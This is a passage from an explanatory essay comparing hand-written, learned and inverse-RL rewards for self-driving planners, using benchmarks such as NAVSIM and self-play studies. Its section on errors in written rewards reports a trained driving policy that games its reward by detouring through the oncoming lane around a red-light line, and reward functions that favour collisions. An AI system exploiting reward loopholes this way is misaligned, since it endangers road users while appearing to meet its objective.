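*MORE* (2026) defines the parts. NC penalises collisions that the car causes, with a smaller penalty for hitting stationary objects, and DAC checks that the car stays on the drivable area. EP measures progress along the route relative to a safe maximum, which the hand-written planner PDM-Closed estimates. TTC checks that the time to collision stays above a threshold, and C measures comfort.

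The benchmark's score is a cost function with the sign reversed, and the benchmark's designers chose its weights. A planner that fails the comfort check loses 2/12 of the score, as much as it would lose by making 40 per cent less progress. A different ratio between these two weights would change how some planners rank.

In *Driving on Registers*, Kirby, Boulch and colleagues (2026) train a planner called DrivoR to predict six parts of this score from camera images. It has to predict them because the simulator calculates the score from an exact map and the recorded future movements of other road users, which a car on the road does not have. DrivoR generates several trajectories and picks the one with the highest predicted total. An engineer can change the weights of the parts without retraining the network, for example to favour progress.

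DrivoR chooses among candidate trajectories based on rules, but it learned to generate those candidates from human driving. It scored 93.1 with the standard training data and 94.6 with 134,000 additional simulated examples, just below the human drivers' 94.8.

Human driving has a larger role in EMPlan, which Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving*, first train on demonstrations and rule-based scores, then fine-tune with the reward

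R = ω₁ log S + ω₂ log NC + ω₃ log DAC + ω₄ log((5EP + 5TTC + 2C) / 12)

S measures how closely a trajectory resembles the human one. If all four weights are 1, R is the logarithm of the NAVSIM score multiplied by S. A near-zero value for NC makes R very low, so fast progress cannot make up for a likely collision.

Fine-tuning also uses "preference" labels, which come from rules rather than from people saying which trajectories they prefer. The pairwise risk labels in the previous section were made the same way. Here, a program keeps the quarter of the candidates closest to the human trajectory, then labels those with a high R as desirable and those with a low R as undesirable.

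Recorded behaviour is also used to correct the rules. According to *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026), NAVSIM's second version does not penalise a planner for breaking a rule that the human driver also broke in the same scene. This makes sense when, for example, roadworks force everyone out of the mapped lane, but it also excuses the planner when the human drove badly.

### What "inverse" means in IRL-VLA

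In *IRL-VLA*, Jiang, Heng and colleagues (2025) learn a reward model and call their method inverse reinforcement learning. They first train a vision-language-action model, a network that plans a trajectory from images and language, to imitate human driving. They then train the reward model and use it to improve the planner by reinforcement learning.

The reward model learns from trajectories that the NAVSIM simulator has scored. Some come from intermediate steps of the planner's calculations and others from clusters of human trajectories. For each trajectory, the model predicts eight rule-based scores for things such as collisions, traffic lights and progress, and it is trained to bring these predictions closer to the simulator's scores. The weights that combine the eight scores come from the benchmark.

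This is not IRL in the sense used by Abbeel and Ng or by Ziebart and colleagues, because it does not use drivers' choices to infer what they want. If the 70 drivers who overtook the slow truck had stayed behind it, maximum-entropy IRL would have inferred different weights, but the NAVSIM scores of the two trajectories would hardly have changed, because rules assign them. The reward model is a fast substitute for the simulator, so it shares any flaw in the simulator's rules.

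Jiang and colleagues describe the final reward as a weighted sum, so good scores elsewhere can partly offset a collision, whereas the NAVSIM benchmark multiplies by the collision score. Reinforcement learning with the weighted-sum reward raised the planner's score on the first stage of a difficult NAVSIM test only from 74.4 to 74.9.

### Simulating what recordings lack

A written reward can score a drive that no human has demonstrated, so engineers can train a planner on rare events by creating them. In DriveRL's training, each vehicle ahead of the car has a 3 per cent chance of being selected for sudden braking, at up to 10 m/s². A selected vehicle then has a 5 per cent chance of braking at each step, so it will almost certainly brake within 22 seconds. The planner therefore often meets emergencies that are rare in the recordings.

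Waymo also gives simulation a central role. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) gives the example of a vehicle that suddenly cuts across three lanes of a freeway. The company argues that simulated traffic has to react to what the car does, which replayed recordings don't allow, and that reactive simulation makes reinforcement learning possible.

The interPlan results support this approach. TerraZero's policy, which was trained in simulation, scored far higher than DTPP, which used a cost function learned through IRL. The two systems differ in much more than their rewards, but the result shows that a system can perform well in unusual scenes without an inferred cost function.

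On HUGSIM, a photorealistic simulator built from four other data sets, the best version of DriveZero still averaged only 46.6 out of 100 and scored 27.6 on the hardest scenes. This version had no training specific to that simulator.

A simulator also covers only the conditions that somebody puts into it. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained policies on a map of Tartu in Estonia. Early policies took sharp curves at impossible speeds, so the researchers added a limit on grip and varied it between about 7 and 13 m/s². The icy road in the earlier example offers about 1 m/s², well below that range, so one policy's 630 years of simulated driving included no ice.

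### Practising against copies of itself

Reactive simulation needs other drivers who respond to the policy being trained. In self-play, that policy also controls the other drivers, so they improve as it does and nobody has to model people.

Distelzweig and colleagues tested such planners in different traffic, using policies trained with two fixed rewards. The simple reward covered only reaching the goal, colliding and leaving the road, and the other added terms such as comfort and lane alignment. Both policies caused few collisions when driving among copies of themselves. The policy with the simple reward caused collisions at least ten times as often among cars controlled by the IDM car-following formula, and training for up to 100 billion steps brought no steady improvement. The increase in collisions was even larger with the more detailed reward.

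Their overall score, which also counts comfort and lane-keeping, shows the same problem. On 1,000 scenes with many interactions, the simple-reward planner scored 59 among copies of itself, 45 among IDM cars and 37 among replayed human drivers. The last figure is low partly because replayed cars cannot make room for the planner.

One remedy is to randomise the reward. At the start of each simulated drive, the simulator draws random weights for each car on features such as comfort and collisions, and gives them to the network as an input. A single network then learns many driving styles and trains in traffic that mixes patient and impatient drivers. Distelzweig and colleagues used this method to create cautious, normal and aggressive traffic. They write that GigaFlow, an earlier self-play system, used it to produce planners that generalise well, but needed 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated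 driving. Engineers still have to choose the range of the weights, which IRL could estimate from real drivers.

Another remedy uses a small amount of human driving. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, point out that a policy rewarded only for arriving safely might drive in reverse or on the wrong side of the road. They first train a policy to imitate a few recordings of human driving, then penalise a new policy for departing from it during self-play. Apart from this penalty, the reward is only +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. They tested the new policy alongside an imitation model called SMART on 10,000 new scenes with replayed human traffic.

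| Method | Human driving used | Caused a collision | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | none | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Self-play with a cloned policy | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| SMART | 30 minutes | 12.5% | 16.8% |
| SMART | 52 days | 1.6% | 1.1% |

Half an hour of recordings cut collisions by two thirds, although the policy left the road more often. Using 30 hours did not clearly reduce collisions further. *SPACeR* (2025) applies the same idea, using a large model of human driving to reward the policy for behaving as people do.

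Both methods need data from people but do not infer a cost function that could be used on its own. They favour actions that people take often, whatever the reason. A model trained to copy 30 minutes of driving may produce the wrong action on an unfamiliar road.

### Errors in written rewards

Sisask and colleagues found a clear example of a written reward failing to produce the intended driving. Their simulator marks a red light with a line across the lane that enters the junction, and crossing the line reduces the reward. In 16 per cent of the 110 red-light violations they examined, the policy drove around the line through the oncoming lane. The policy also ran many stop signs, because the researchers had not included a penalty for doing so. Their map did not distinguish stop signs from give-way signs, which are much more common in Tartu.

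IRL might not have prevented the first error. If crossing that line were the only feature for red lights, a fitted cost function would have the same loophole, whatever the feature's weight. Recordings of drivers waiting at red lights would show that the model's predictions were wrong, but somebody would still have to add the missing feature. A cloned policy might help more, since drivers seldom enter the oncoming lane to avoid a light.

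The size of the penalties is also hard to get right. Knox and colleagues used nine published reward functions to compare a car that drives well but crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. Seven of the nine gave the car that crashed a higher total reward.

They then calculated how often a car could crash before a reward function would favour leaving it parked. If p is the share of trips that succeed, the break-even point is where

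reward(parked) = p × reward(success) + (1 − p) × reward(crash)

By a rough estimate from American crash data, none of the nine reward functions required the car to drive more safely than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. Even the strictest allowed about 2,000 times as many crashes as that driver would have. All eight teams that described how they designed their rewards had adjusted them by trial and error until the policy drove acceptably.

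Those reward functions date from 2021 or earlier, but the same check works on the reward in *DriveZero*. If we ignore discounting and assume that a parked car gets the full quality score, parking earns 1, a successful drive earns 1.5, and a crash halfway earns 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. Parking earns more than crashing, so this reward passes the first test. The break-even point is p = 0.75, so driving earns more than parking on average if fewer than one in four 22-second drives ends in a crash.

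DriveRL is far safer than that, because it can usually avoid a crash without giving up much reward. The size of the collision penalty matters when safety and progress conflict. If the car could reach its goal only by pulling into a small gap, it would maximise this reward by taking the gap at any collision risk below 25 per cent. Accident statistics, which Knox and colleagues used for their comparison, are a better guide to the right penalty than recordings of ordinary driving.

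The relative penalties are questionable too. At the base values, the penalty for leaving the road is twice that for hitting another vehicle, which gives DriveRL an incentive to collide rather than swerve onto an empty verge.

### Scoring higher than the human driver

The best version of DriveZero scored 95.3 on NAVSIM, above the human drivers' 94.8, but this does not show that it drives better. The human trajectories caused no collisions, never left the road, and lost points almost entirely on progress, where they scored 87.5 and DriveZero scored 92.5. DriveZero scored 99.2 on collisions. *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026) reports that the test has 12,146 scenes, so a score of 99.2 is equivalent to about 97 full collisions. Some of these may be due to the replayed traffic, which fits the human trajectory perfectly and cannot react to any other.

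The DriveZero paper shows scenes in which the human hesitates or stays stopped although the road ahead is clear, while DriveZero drives on. The human may have been inattentive, may have been letting somebody go first, or may have seen something the recording missed. NAVSIM counts the delay as lost progress whatever the reason.

The benchmark is also losing its value for comparing planners. KE:SAI's post says progress on it has begun to level off and that planners now add a great deal of complexity for small gains. The group has moved its competition to AlpaSim, where the car's actions change what it sees next. AlpaSim still scores driving with rules about progress, collisions and leaving the road.

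People can also judge the driving directly. *NTR* (2026) describes a Waymo benchmark in which human raters score several trajectories for each scene from 0 to 10. A planner gets the score of the trajectory closest to its own, with a deduction if the two are too far apart. These ratings include preferences that nobody has turned into a rule, but only for scenes the raters have seen.

Waymo also checks its own cars' driving with an AI system called the Critic, which looks for undesirable behaviour in simulation and on the road, including unsafe or illegal driving, rough turns and uncomfortable braking. In describing the Critic, Waymo does not explain who decides how much discomfort is acceptable. A separate system checks every planned trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws, much as DriveIRL's safety filter screens candidate trajectories.

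### Predicting other drivers

An engineer can decide how an automated car should trade delay against closeness to other vehicles, but has to learn from observation how human drivers make that trade. A hand-written reward might make overtaking a slow truck the best choice, but only driving data can show that, for example, 30 drivers in 100 stay behind it. Planners need this information to anticipate what other cars will do, and simulators need it to produce realistic traffic.

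Distelzweig and colleagues measured how closely different kinds of simulated traffic resembled real traffic. On 1,000 randomly chosen scenes, recordings of the real traffic scored 0.80, the highest score one could expect.

| Simulated traffic | Realism |
|---|---|
| SMART, which imitates human driving | 0.74 |
| Self-play with randomised rewards, three styles | 0.68 to 0.70 |
| IDM | 0.67 |
| Self-play with a simple fixed reward | 0.64 |

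Human data clearly helped, but SMART is a form of behaviour cloning and does not infer a cost function. To be worth the extra work, IRL would have to predict better than such models in some setting. It is most likely to do so where the road or traffic has changed but drivers' preferences have not, which this test did not cover. The human collision-avoidance models suggest that slow perception and wrong expectations also affect how drivers respond in emergencies, so an inferred cost function would not be enough there without a model of those limits.

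When Xiaomi's engineers moved DriveRL from the benchmark to a small fleet of real cars, they switched to self-play because traffic controlled by rules or recordings does not respond to the car as real drivers do. They demonstrated the self-play version on a crowded city street, but *DriveZero* gives no collision or intervention rates for the fleet. Self-play had made little difference on nuPlan, where IDM controls the reacting vehicles.
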